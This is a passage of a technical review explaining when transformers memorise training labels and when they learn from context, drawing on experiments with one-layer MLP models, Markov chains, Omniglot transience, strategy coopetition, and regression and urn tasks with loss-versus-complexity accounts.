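The wait also depends exponentially on β₀, which differs from seed to seed. It is about 277 units for β₀ = −0.1 and 227 for β₀ = 0.1.

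To find out how long memorisation takes, Nguyen and Reddy trained the MLP on its own with different numbers of items. The clock's final reading grew roughly as K^0.7, so ten times as many items took about five times as long to memorise. Copying wins if the clock's final reading is longer than the wait for copying, which puts the threshold at

K\* ∝ (N e^(−β₀))^(1/0.7).

A change of 0.1 in β₀ moves this threshold by about 15%, so when K is near 10,000, some seeds are above their own threshold and others are below it.

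The formula also predicts that the threshold grows with context length N as N^1.43. In the original transformer, Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41. Doubling N from 100 to 200 items should multiply the threshold by about 2.7, to roughly 27,000 items.

Copying can also fail to develop for reasons other than memorisation. In the standard data, w starts to grow because the labels in a context rarely split evenly. If 55 of the 100 labels are +1, the query's label is +1 with probability 55%, so adding up all the labels predicts it better than guessing. This pushes w above zero, which lets β grow.

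When Nguyen and Reddy trained on contexts with exactly 50 labels of each kind, the threshold was much higher and many more runs never learned to copy. In the theory, training can initially move such a network away from copying. Of the 99 items that do not match the query, 50 have the wrong label and 49 have the right one, so a model gains slightly by attending less to the match and predicting the less common label among the other items. A network can therefore fail to use its context properly because copying is hard to start learning, as well as because memorisation has made copying unnecessary.

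### Limited capacity or relative speed

One explanation of the switch near 10,000 is *capacity*, meaning that the network memorises when the items fit into its weights and copies when they don't. The other is *speed*, meaning that the items would still fit, but the network learns to copy before it has finished memorising them.

The evidence suggests that speed, rather than capacity, determines whether this network memorises or copies. Trained alone, the same MLP memorised up to 10,000 items almost perfectly, and a rough calculation suggests it could have stored many more. One of its layers has 512 × 512 weights, or about 262,000. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports that transformers trained on random binary sequences stored between 0.5 and 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, this layer alone could hold more than 100,000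 one-bit labels. In very long runs, some networks that had learned to copy later memorised their items too.

The effect of context length is stronger evidence against a simple capacity limit. A longer context does not change how much the MLP can store, so such a limit would leave the threshold unchanged. Instead, the threshold rose with almost exactly the exponent predicted from the separate memorisation runs. The split between seeds is also evidence against a simple capacity limit, since networks of identical size ended up with different abilities.

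The theory predicts how the threshold changes but doesn't explain why it is near 10,000, because its time units are arbitrary. Also, no experiment can run forever, so the claim that the clock stops at a finite reading is an extrapolation.

Capacity could still decide the outcome in other settings, as Nguyen and Reddy acknowledge. If an MLP is too small to memorise all its items, c₁ never reaches zero, so the model keeps progressing towards copying and always learns it eventually. The same happens when some items are too rare to memorise, however large the MLP is.

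*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* proves a similar result for a two-layer transformer that has already memorised its common associations. Memorisation multiplies the gradient towards copying by

f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v,

where f_r is the share of queries about rare tokens that the network cannot memorise, and f_v is the share of the remaining queries whose answer in the context differs from the usual one. If both are 10%, the factor is 0.19, so copying still develops, with about a fifth of the gradient. If both are zero, the factor is zero. Even a small share of the conflicting answers that make tasks mutually exclusive therefore keeps some pressure on the network to learn copying.

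### A transformer with both thresholds

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found a speed threshold and evidence of a capacity threshold in the same network. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K *Markov chains*, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities.

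To predict the next state, the network could count which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. It could also identify which of the K training chains had produced the sequence and recall that chain's table. Gibson and colleagues call this second strategy memorisation. It uses the context to identify the chain, so it is not a direct solution, but it still fails on new chains. This makes it closer to what Rajendran and colleagues call learner overfitting.

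The networks went straight to recalling tables below the first threshold, at about 94 chains, and learned to count above it. To test whether learning speed was responsible, Gibson and colleagues made the gradient ten times smaller for one attention pattern that counting requires, without changing what the network computed. The threshold roughly doubled. This is probably the cleanest evidence for speed in either study, because the intervention changed neither the network's capacity nor how well either strategy could fit the data.

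In another experiment, they gave the network an extra input that identified the chain behind each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. They attribute this to faster memorisation. But the extra input also removes any doubt about which chain generated the sequence, so the recall strategy can reach a lower error. That lower error may explain part of the increase.

Above the first threshold, networks learned to count and later switched to recalling tables, if there were not too many chains. The delay before the switch grew steeply with K. Gibson and colleagues fitted it with a curve proportional to 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is the second threshold, above which the network should count indefinitely. On this curve, halving the distance to K₂ quadruples the delay. The fit put K₂ at about 7,000 chains, while extrapolating from the share of chains that the networks memorised gave about 5,000.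 Both figures are inferred, not directly observed in a network that had permanently stopped memorising, and the loss was still falling slowly at high K.

A stripped-down model of the recall strategy suggests that capacity is limited more by storing and retrieving the chains' transition tables than by recognising thousands of chains. Removing a hidden layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into transition probabilities lowered capacity about tenfold, while changing the depth of the part that identifies the chain made almost no difference.

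On this account, the network first learns whichever strategy is faster to learn, and whether memorisation can eventually replace counting depends on the network's capacity. The threshold near 10,000 items in the one-layer network would then be due to the relative speed of learning the two strategies rather than to capacity.

### What the explanations predict for larger models

If capacity sets the threshold, a larger model should need more distinct items before it learns to copy. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy found that storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters should roughly double the threshold.

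The speed explanation can also predict a higher threshold in a larger model. In the same experiments, larger transformers memorised faster, needing fewer presentations of each sequence. If a larger model memorises twice as fast but learns to copy no faster, the K^0.7 law puts its threshold about 2.7 times as high. A higher threshold is therefore weak evidence for either explanation. It does support the concern about overparameterised models, because a set of tasks varied enough to make a small model use its context may not be varied enough for a large one.

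If a larger model also learns to copy faster, the two explanations predict different thresholds. The speed threshold could stay the same or even fall, while a capacity threshold would keep rising. On regression tasks, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports that making a small transformer wider or deeper raised the number of training tasks it needed, but widening a larger transformer had no effect. A simple limit on storage does not explain why the threshold stopped rising. Size may also change the relative complexity of the two solutions, which experiments on regression and urn tasks measure more directly.

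A better test would change how fast the model learns one strategy while keeping the model's size fixed, as Gibson and colleagues did with the gradient for counting.

### When memory and copying share parts

The one-layer network can copy only because each item arrives joined to its label. In ordinary text, a word and the word that follows it are separate tokens, so copying usually takes two attention layers, one to link each token to the token before it and one to search for the match. Nguyen and Reddy found that the wait for copying also grew in proportion to context length in a two-layer transformer. But in the simplified two-layer network of Gibson and colleagues, the wait for counting grew as N/log N, so the exact rates depend on the task and the architecture.

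Some evidence supports the assumption that memory and copying are independent. If their logits add, a network that copies well should have a high loss on the memory test. With no match in the context, the attention layer selects the most similar item and adds a large logit for that item's label, which is wrong half the time. The original transformer showed almost exactly the predicted relation between the two losses. The memory test may therefore underestimate what the MLP has stored, because a strong copying logit can override a weaker memory.

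But the MLP could memorise alone only because the query was a single token that identified the item completely. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy used random sequences of 100 bits, and a network had to recognise a sequence from its earlier bits before it could recall the next bit. They found that one-layer models whose attention weights stayed at zero throughout training failed to learn the sequences. When they replaced the whole training set with new random sequences halfway through training, accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model memorised some of the new sequences after seeing them once. The attention layer had apparently learned a general way of summarising a sequence, which made new sequences easier to memorise.

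The strategies in the Markov-chain network also share parts. Counting and the more accurate form of recall both start by attending to the previous state. Training that improves this step helps both strategies, so the rate equations for two separate parts would misdescribe their competition.

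## Transformers that use the context first and stop later

The Markov-chain networks of Gibson and colleagues counted first and later switched to recalling stored tables. Transformers trained on handwritten characters with fixed labels can change in a similar way. They copy labels from the context at first, and come to rely on associations stored in their weights only after much longer training. Stored labels would have worked from the start, so the five-step argument needs an explanation of why these transformers learn to use the context first.

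### Data that favour in-context learning

Chan and colleagues varied the training data in their Omniglot experiments to find out what leads a transformer to learn from context when every character has a fixed label. Each run lasted 500,000 steps.

They began with *burstiness*, the tendency of an item to appear several times close together. In their bursty sequences, the query's character and one other each appeared three times among the eight drawings, so the model could not succeed by giving the most common label. In the other sequences they drew all eight at random from 1,600 characters, so the context contained the query's character only about once in 200 sequences. As the share of bursty sequences rose, the models got better at new characters and worse at recalling familiar ones. The loss explains much of this, because a model can't answer by copying when the query's character is missing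 from the context.

Three other changes are more informative, because Chan and colleagues kept 90% of the sequences bursty throughout:

- In-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which they reached by rotating and mirroring the drawings. Memory got worse, and not only because each character was rarer. With 1,600 characters, the models learned labels more slowly even for the same number of appearances per character.
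- In-context learning also improved when each character had several possible labels, with one choice for the whole of a sequence. This makes the tasks partly mutually exclusive.
- Models that saw twenty people's drawings of each character learned from context better than models that saw a single image of each. This surprised the researchers, since varied drawings make both strategies harder. They seem to hinder memorising more than copying.

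In all these experiments, a gain in one ability came with a loss in the other. Models had both only when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues used a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of the character with rank x is proportional to 1/x^α. With α = 1 and 12,800 characters, the ten most common characters make up about 29% of all draws, and the rarest appears once in about 128,000. Models trained on this mixture memorised the ten most common characters, never memorised the rare ones, and could learn new ones from context. But when Chan and colleagues allowed any label as an answer, instead of only the two in the context, these models often did not use the context and gave a label that was not in it.

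The architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and have no attention layers, never did better than chance on new characters in 60 runs with different depths and learning rates. The transformers recalled familiar characters at least as well, so the recurrent networks did not fail because they were better at memorising.

### In-context learning fades while the loss keeps falling

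Some of these runs lost part of their in-context learning before the end. This is expected when some sequences are not bursty, because the model can answer those only from memory. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) made every sequence bursty, so that explanation could not apply. They trained the same 12-layer transformer on 1,600 characters for up to 50 million steps, 100 times as long as before.

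Their in-context test used familiar characters but randomly replaced the training labels with 0 and 1. Accuracy on this test peaked after the point where the earlier runs had stopped, then slowly declined, while recall of the training labels rose slowly. The training loss kept falling even though the model already answered every training query correctly. The researchers call this loss of in-context learning *transience*.

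The model could not have been memorising whole sequences, because more than 10²⁷ are possible and training used only 1.6 billion (50 million steps of 32 sequences). But each character appeared as the query about a million times, so the model had many chances to memorise its label.

The transformers therefore learned to use the context before they switched to the direct solution, so which strategy a model ends up with depends on when training stops. This makes it more plausible that early stopping explains the 98.1% that Rajendran and colleagues measured on Omniglot with fixed labels. A model can also lose an ability while its training loss is still falling.

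Singh and colleagues then changed one setting at a time, with two random seeds each:

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend | About as fast |
| Wider layers | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings of each character (10 to 20) | Higher | Faster |
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| Skewed frequencies, α = 1 | Much later | Slower |
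| Moderate penalty on large weights | Similar or higher | None seen |

Adding characters helped more than adding drawings of each character. With 256,000 drawings in total, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. With α = 2, where ten characters make up 94% of all samples, in-context learning never appeared.

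The effect also occurs with data other than drawings. Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with the vectors that LLaMA language models use for fragments of words, and grouped these vectors into thousands of artificial classes. In-context learning did not always appear on these data, but whenever it did, it later faded.

#### The effect of regularisation

The penalty in the last row of the table, called L2 regularisation, adds a small coefficient times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With a moderate coefficient, in-context learning lasted to the end of the run, and recall of familiar characters rose and then faded instead. With a coefficient above 0.0001, in-context learning became transient again and the models never recalled familiar characters.

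Singh and colleagues infer that copying needs smaller weights than memorising does. This fits the explanation suggested for the pose task, that memorising has lower loss but higher complexity. Weight decay on the attention layers alone did not preserve in-context learning, but weight decay on the feedforward layers or the image encoder helped. Yin and colleagues also got their best results by penalising only the image encoder.

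The researchers suspected that the two strategies compete for space inside the network, which would explain why wider models kept in-context learning for longer. To check this, they trained models on data that only one strategy could solve. Extra width consistently helped the models that had to memorise but not those that had to copy. So width probably protected in-context learning by reducing the competition, although the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

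#### Two strategies with perfect accuracy and different losses

The loss favours one of the strategies even if both answer every training query correctly, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the model gives the right label a higher probability. The loss is 0.001 at a probability of 99.9%, and 0.0001 at 99.99%.

Singh and colleagues proposed that copying a label from the context is slightly less certain than recalling a stored one, because some attention always goes to the wrong items and the query has to be matched with another person's drawing of the same character. In-context learning also eventually disappears in the two-predictor model that a different group, Chan and colleagues, published in 2024.

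### A two-layer model and four tests

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the rise and fall in a much smaller transformer to see what happens inside the network (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*). The transformer had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feedforward layers. The data had 12,800 characters with fixed labels, and each sequence contained only two labelled drawings and a query that showed one of the same two characters.

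They measured the network's strategy with four tests. Suppose that in training alpha always has label 24, beta 25 and gamma 26, and that the query is a new drawing of alpha. Three strategies would then give these answers:

| Test | Context | Copying | Stored label alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | alpha 0, beta 1 | 0 | guess | guess |
| In-weights | beta 25, gamma 26 | wrong | 24 | wrong |
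| Right label, wrong drawing | beta 24, gamma 26 | guess | 24 | 24 |
| Flip | alpha 25, beta 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

Except on the in-weights test, the main scores are based on only the two labels in the context, so guessing gives 50%. In the flip test, the labels in the context conflict with those from training. A score of 100% means that the network follows the context, and 0% means that it follows the labels from training.

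The network learned to copy early, and at first copying determined most of its answers on the flip test. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, it could both copy labels from the context and use the labels it had learned in training, but it relied increasingly on the learned labels and its flip score fell steadily. By the end, the flip score was 0%, and the network scored 98.7% when the right label was attached to the wrong drawing.

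Yet the network had hardly learned the direct solution. When the right label was missing from the context, its accuracy over all 12,800 labels was 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing. It had learned the hybrid in the last column, which takes the *pairing* of character and label from the weights but can only give a label that appears in the context. Singh and colleagues call this *context-constrained in-weights learning*.

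The hybrid is easier than full recall because choosing between the two labels in the context takes 1 bit, whereas picking one label out of 12,800 takes 13.6 bits. The model therefore needs only a rough association between each character and its label, and the training data never required a more precise one.

This network does not quite fit the distinction between a direct solution and a context-using strategy. Its predictions depend on the support set, so this is not complete memorisation, but it fails on new characters just as the lookup table does. The usual tests could also mislead an experimenter. Removing the correct label from the context ruins the network's predictions, which might look like proof that it learns from context, but swapping the two labels shows that it does not.

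The larger models of 2023 may have ended up with a similar mixture. In a version with a fixed image encoder, accuracy on familiar characters rose sooner when the right label was in the context. With 1,600 characters, the models could follow the context when it relabelled familiar characters as 0 and 1. But in the flip test, where the context swapped two labels from training, they followed it in at most half of the cases, even at their best.

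### The first layer switches and the second stays the same

Copying and the hybrid use the two layers as follows:

- To copy, each label in the context attends to the drawing just before it in the first layer, and so picks up information about that drawing. In the second layer, the query attends to the label whose drawing it resembles and outputs that label.
- In the hybrid, each label attends to itself in the first layer. In the second layer, the query attends to the label that went with its character in training and outputs it.

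The second layer works nearly the same way in both. It compares the query with what the first layer placed at each label's position, then passes on the best match. Singh and colleagues believe that in the hybrid, the first layer turns a label into something like a typical drawing of its character, so that the same comparison works, but they could not check this directly.

They checked where the change takes place by combining weights from different moments of the same training run. When they took the second layer from the end of training and everything else from an earlier moment, the network used whichever strategy, copying or the hybrid, the original had used at that earlier moment. When they kept the first layer from an earlier moment and took the second from later ones, the network also kept the earlier strategy. The move from copying to the hybrid therefore happened almost entirely in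 the first layer.

A one-layer network can also learn the hybrid, but the two-layer network had come to depend on its first layer for it. Removing the first layer's contribution to what the second layer searches reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 57.5%.

### In-context learning came more easily when it was not the only option

Reshuffling the labels makes copying the only workable strategy, and it was the most effective remedy in the image experiments with MAML. But when Singh and colleagues trained this small transformer with labels reshuffled in every sequence, it unexpectedly made almost no progress for a long time. With fixed labels, which also allow the hybrid strategy to work, copying appeared quickly.

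This happens because copying and the hybrid share the second layer. Copying needs both layers, and neither helps much until the other is in place. When the hybrid is also possible, learning it also helps to form the second layer, which copying can then use.

Singh and colleagues tested the explanation by training again on reshuffled labels, using a frozen second layer from the end of the fixed-label run. The network learned to copy quickly. That layer might have helped because of the earlier copying phase, so they also took second layers from a run on data that only the hybrid could solve. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences allowed copying to develop. Earlier layers had not developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialised.

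They also continued training networks from the hybrid-only run on the standard fixed-label data. Networks from early in the run copied for a while before returning to the hybrid, but those in which the hybrid was complete never copied.

From these results they draw three conditions for in-context learning to appear on data that do not require it:

1. It must be *useful*, meaning that it reduces the loss.
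2. It must be *on the way*, meaning that it shares enough parts with the final strategy for training to pass close to it.
3. It must be *fast*, meaning that it develops before the final strategy is complete.

Only the second condition is new. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, memorising and copying developed in two separate parts of the network, so progress in one could only slow the other. Here each strategy also helps to build the other. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a related account, in which a model approximates the general solution before it reaches the memorising one.

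Two simpler explanations failed. Copying is not a necessary step towards the hybrid, because the hybrid developed at about the usual speed when the researchers stopped the first layer from attending to the previous item. Copying also did not depend on lucky initial weights. When the researchers restarted training from the same weights with the three first-layer heads responsible for copying disabled, other heads took over after a slight delay.

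### A toy loss with shared parts

Singh and colleagues reduced this to a loss function with four lists of numbers, each with a target. Lists b and c stand for the shared second layer, a for the first layer's part in copying, and d for its part in the hybrid. Copying works when a, b and c match their targets, and the hybrid works when b, c and d do. The hybrid is slower to learn because d has 160 numbers, while the other lists have 20 each.

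In outline, the loss is

(copying error + μ) × hybrid error + α × overlap.

The overlap represents the competition for the first layer, and it is large when a and d are both far from zero. When the constant μ is above zero, copying is slightly worse than the hybrid in the long run, because even a perfect copying mechanism leaves some loss that only a perfect hybrid can remove.

The multiplication explains why copying rises and then falls. The copying error shrinks first because a is short. The gradient towards the hybrid is proportional to the first bracket, so it shrinks too, but μ, which is 0.1 in the simulations, keeps copying from reducing it to zero, and the hybrid continues to improve slowly. As the hybrid's error approaches zero, so does the gradient that drives copying, and the overlap term then pushes a back to zero. This is an asymmetric form of gradient starvation, because copying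 only slows the hybrid, while a complete hybrid removes all the pressure to copy.

The researchers built this loss to behave like their transformer, so the fact that it does is only modest evidence. The loss is useful because it makes a prediction about μ. With μ = 0, the bracket can fall to zero, the hybrid stops improving, and the strategy that came first remains. In simulations with μ = 0, copying did remain.

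### Identical drawings make in-context learning last

To bring the transformer closer to μ = 0, Singh and colleagues looked for why copying was at a disadvantage. Copying has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, while the hybrid matches it with a label that never varies. They therefore made the matching drawing in the context identical to the query. Each character still had twenty drawings across training, so its label was as hard to memorise as before.

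In-context learning then lasted, with the score on the flip test rising to 100% and staying there, even though the fixed labels still allowed the model to use the hybrid in every sequence. With identical drawings, in-context learning also showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer transformer from the 2023 experiments, but it fades so slowly in that model that it had not disappeared in the comparison run either.

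Training settled on copying once the researchers had removed copying's disadvantage, whereas the five-step argument predicts that training will settle on the direct solution when two strategies fit equally well. The researchers did not show that the two losses became exactly equal, and copying may even have gained an advantage. Either way, a small difference in fit seems to have determined the final strategy, and the relative speed of learning determined which strategy the model used earlier. Neither effect requires a built-in preference for the direct solution.

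It also helps explain why varied drawings in the earlier experiments encouraged in-context learning at first but made it fade faster. Variation across the training set makes labels harder to memorise, whereas variation between the query and its match makes copying less exact. When the query and its match are identical drawings, only the first kind of variation remains. The same is often true of ordinary text, because a repeated word usually reappears in exactly the same form. This may be one reason language models retain in-context learning, but these experiments did not include them.

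The small model's final state was not always so clear. When the researchers added feedforward layers and used only five drawings per character, in-context learning disappeared and later came back. All such results show only what a network had learned by the time the researchers stopped training it.

### When memorising comes first

The order can also be reversed. The two-layer transformer in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* first stores associations, and rare items and conflicting answers later lead it to develop in-context learning.

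The results probably differ because the networks memorise at different speeds. In this study, each token looks the same every time it appears. The study's mathematical analysis reduces all the stored associations to a single adjustable quantity, while copying needs three quantities to grow together, much like the earlier illustration with a direct weight and a product. Singh and colleagues' network had to learn labels for 12,800 characters from varied drawings, which takes much longer, so copying had time to appear.

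*Invariant Learning Dynamics* proves that, once memorising is complete, no gradient pushes the network towards copying if the data contain no rare items and no conflicting answers. This agrees with the experiment by Singh and colleagues, where the fixed-label data meet both conditions and the network never learned to copy once the hybrid was fully formed.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics* also gives a reason why bursts help. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, the gradient towards copying is about b times as large, because each appearance adds the same evidence and the irrelevant pairs cancel out on average.

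Circuits also cooperate in a three-layer version with one head per layer. Any two of the layers can copy from the context, and the starting weights determine which two do. Sometimes one pair became the copying circuit because a second pair had a large starting weight. The second pair probably suppressed a third, which needed the same layer for a different function. So even when all the competing circuits copy from the context, the strength of a circuit's own starting weights does not reliably predict whether it will prevail.

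### Reusing layers

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, asked whether the way a network gets its depth affects which strategy survives. They returned to the fixed-label Omniglot task with every sequence bursty, trained for 40 million steps, and compared four transformers:

- an ordinary one with twelve layers;
- an ordinary one with four layers;
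- a *looped* one, which applies the same four layers three times in a row;
- a *grown* one, which starts with four layers and duplicates the middle four after 50,000 steps and again after 100,000, with the copies free to change independently.

In-context learning rose early and then gradually declined. The looped and grown models kept more of it than the ordinary twelve-layer model and were worse at recalling familiar characters.

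The number of weights can't be the whole explanation for this result. The looped model has only four distinct layers rather than twelve, so it has less room to store labels, which fits the concern about overparameterised models. But the grown model ends up with twelve separate layers, and it performed much like the ordinary four-layer model it started from. The looped model also recalled fewer familiar characters than the grown model, and so presumably fewer than the four-layer model, which has as many distinct layers as the looped one. The four-layer model's good performance is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 experiments, which found no consistent effect of depth.

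With reshuffled labels, the looped, grown and four-layer models learned to copy earlier than the twelve-layer model, but all four were close to 100% within a million steps. Transformers therefore do not always show the long delay that Singh and colleagues saw with reshuffled labels.

Kapl and colleagues found a similar tendency in language models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text. When given eight worked examples of school mathematics problems, the largest grown model was about 7 percentage points more accurate on new problems than an ordinary model trained on the same text. They trained only one model of each kind at each size, so chance may account for part of the difference.

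Of the twelve attention heads in the largest grown model that were best at finding earlier matches, ten descended from two heads that were already good at it before the first duplication. This suggests that growth could favour the context if copying develops early, because duplicating layers at that stage multiplies the copying heads before the model becomes as good at memorising. Kapl and colleagues suggest that this may make copying harder to displace, but they have not tested that explanation separately.

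## Regression and urn tasks: training loss against complexity

In the experiments with handwritten characters, copying seemed to have a slightly higher loss than using stored labels, but nobody could calculate the minimum of either loss. This is possible in linear regression, because researchers can write down the best predictions for a model that has memorised its training tasks and for one that treats every task as new. They can then check which of the two a trained network resembles.

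### How many training tasks a model needs

Raventós, Paul and colleagues made this comparison in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each of their tasks is a hidden list w of eight numbers. Each example pairs an input x, also eight numbers, with a target y, which is w·x (the sum of the products of matching entries) plus noise. The transformer predicts each target from up to 15 earlier examples. They trained it on a fixed set of lists drawn from a normal distribution and tested it on new lists from the same distribution.

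They compared the transformer with two methods:

- The first stores every training list and averages them, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the list's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance, 0.25. A list with an error of 1 gets about 400 times the weight of a list with an error of 4.
- *Ridge regression* stores no lists. It fits w to the examples while keeping the entries of w small: ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the example inputs and y their targets.

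Averaging stored lists gives the lowest possible training loss for any finite set of training tasks, but ridge regression is the best possible method on new tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if it had stored the lists. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Longer training moved its predictions away from ridge regression when the number of tasks was just below a threshold, which was between 16,384 and 32,768. Above the threshold, longer training moved them closer to ridge regression, even though storing the lists would have given a lower training loss. A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and the threshold stayed in that range when the model was trained four times as long.

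Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer might have stored its many tasks imprecisely. They compared it with a predictor that stored each task's list of numbers, blurred by whatever amount worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. The threshold also grew only in proportion to the length of the lists, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for eight numbers to 2¹⁶ for 32, while the number of lists needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially.

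*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) found that image classification also needed thousands of tasks. The tasks were made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random linear projection and permuting the ten labels. Shuffled labels usually rule out a direct solution, but here each task also had its own projection, so a model can identify the task from a scrambled image and infer which label order applies. A simple network that received only the query could fit many of these tasks, and the number grew in proportion to the network's size.

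The transformer's behaviour changed twice as the number of training tasks increased. With few tasks, it answered correctly from the first query and did not improve with examples, as expected of a direct solution. With more tasks, it used the examples, but only to identify tasks from training. With at least 8,192 tasks, it could learn new ones. After 99 examples, a transformer trained on scrambled digits reached 73.7% accuracy on new digit tasks and 62.2% on scrambled pictures of clothing.

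Having many tasks could also delay learning. The loss sometimes stayed almost flat for tens of thousands of steps, especially with small batches. Using one fixed label order for part of every batch removed the delay, and the model still learned to generalise. Similarly, the small Omniglot transformer learned to copy sooner when fixed labels gave it another strategy to learn.

### Two predictors with different priors

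*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes these results in Bayesian terms. Its *memorising predictor* assumes that every task is one of those seen in training. It averages the predictions for those tasks, weighting each by how probable the task is given the context. The *generalising predictor* does the same over the whole distribution the training tasks were drawn from. In regression, these predictors are the averaged lists and ridge regression, respectively.

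The simplest setting has urns containing balls of several colours. In an example with two colours, red and white, one training urn has 80% red balls and the other has 20%. After three red balls and one white, the memorising predictor gives the 80% urn a probability of 94% and predicts red next with a probability of 76%. The generalising predictor adds one to each colour's count and predicts red with a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. For a new urn with 60% red balls, the generalising predictor's estimate approaches 60% as more balls are drawn, while the memorising predictor's estimate settles on 80%.

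The memorising predictor in the urn and regression tasks still needs the context to identify a known task, just as recalling a known Markov chain requires context. A network that uses this predictor has therefore not reached complete memorisation.

The third setting, classification, does include a direct solution. It adapts Nguyen and Reddy's fixed-label items by adding noise each time an item appears. The memorising predictor compares the query with its stored items and ignores the context, while the generalising predictor copies labels from similar items in the context.

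### Loss advantage minus complexity penalty

Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a network's predictions are a mixture of the two predictors, and that training changes the proportions as if the network were weighing evidence for each. The log-odds in favour of memorising are

η = γ t^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC, with ΔC = ln 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β).

The first term is the evidence from the training data. ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's, and is usually positive. The memorising predictor's advantage counts for more as the number of training steps t increases. If a network used its data perfectly, the evidence would grow in proportion to t. Real networks learn less from each further step, so the formula uses t^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1. The constant γ sets the overall scale.

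The second term is a prior preference for simple solutions. C_M and C_G are the complexities, in bits, of the memorising and generalising predictors. If β = 1, every extra bit halves a predictor's prior probability, and a smaller β weakens the penalty.

The memorising predictor's share of the mixture is 1/(1 + e^(−η)). When η is −2 its share is 12%, when η is 0 it is 50%, and when η is 2 it is 88%. Setting η to zero gives the time to transience, when memorising overtakes generalising:

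t\* = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so doubling the complexity term quadruples the time. Some made-up values show the effect of each term:

| Complexity term ΔC | Loss term γΔL | Steps until memorising takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 40,000 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 160,000 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 640,000 |

Adding training tasks makes the memorising predictor more complex. It also reduces that predictor's loss advantage, because a large enough set of training tasks resembles the whole distribution. The time to transience should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks. Memorising takes over almost at once when there are few tasks, but with very many it may not take over before training ends, so the experiment appears to have a threshold in the number of tasks.

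#### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and varied the context length, the number of dimensions and the width of the feedforward layers. For each combination, they fitted α, β and γ to the networks' predictions, using 80% of the pairings of training time and number of tasks and keeping the rest for testing. In regression, the mean R² was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. In classification, the mean agreement with the networks' predictions was 0.92, and in the urn task, the mean rank correlation was 0.97.

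These are very good fits for three parameters, especially since each set of three had to cover 11 training runs. Removing any one parameter made the fits worse. Without α, for instance, the formula predicted that networks would memorise much too quickly.

The fits are weaker evidence that the second term measures complexity. Any penalty that grew with the number of tasks at about the right rate might fit equally well, and β lets the researchers adjust that rate. They also excluded the earliest part of training, when the networks resembled neither predictor.

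The complexity estimate for each predictor is the smallest size that any of four compression programs achieved on a file containing its code and any numbers it had to store. The lists in a regression task are random and hardly compress, so the memorising predictor's file grows roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. But file size does not reflect how hard an operation is for a transformer to learn, and short code can describe a hard one.

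### When memorising is simpler

This weakness appeared in the classification runs with 16-dimensional items. With few items, the two predictors had almost the same training loss and file size. The formula therefore predicted no strong preference, but the networks clearly memorised. Wurgaft and colleagues took this as a sign that memorising a few items is substantially simpler for a transformer than copying. To correct the estimate, they multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five in these runs.

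The correction is ad hoc, but the observation behind it is some of the best support for step 4 of the five-step argument. The task had a true direct solution, the two strategies fitted the training data almost equally well, and the networks learned the direct solution. However, this observation applies only to small numbers of items.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) instead measured complexity inside trained networks. Their measure, the *local learning coefficient*, is roughly the number of parameters a solution effectively uses. To estimate it, they made small random changes to the weights and recorded how much the loss rose. A solution counts as simple if most changes barely raise the loss.

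They trained a two-layer transformer on nearly the same regression problem as Raventós and colleagues:

- With very few tasks, the network went straight to memorising.
- With 16 to 128 tasks, it first approached ridge regression and then left it for memorising.
- With 362 or more, it approached ridge regression and stayed there.

The memorising networks became more complex as the number of tasks rose, and became more complex than ridge regression at about the point where networks began to take the detour. With very few tasks, memorising had both lower loss and lower complexity, so neither loss nor complexity favoured the general method. With more tasks, memorising still had lower loss but was more complex. Yin and colleagues' view that memorising is more complex therefore holds only once there are enough tasks, as the four-character game suggested.

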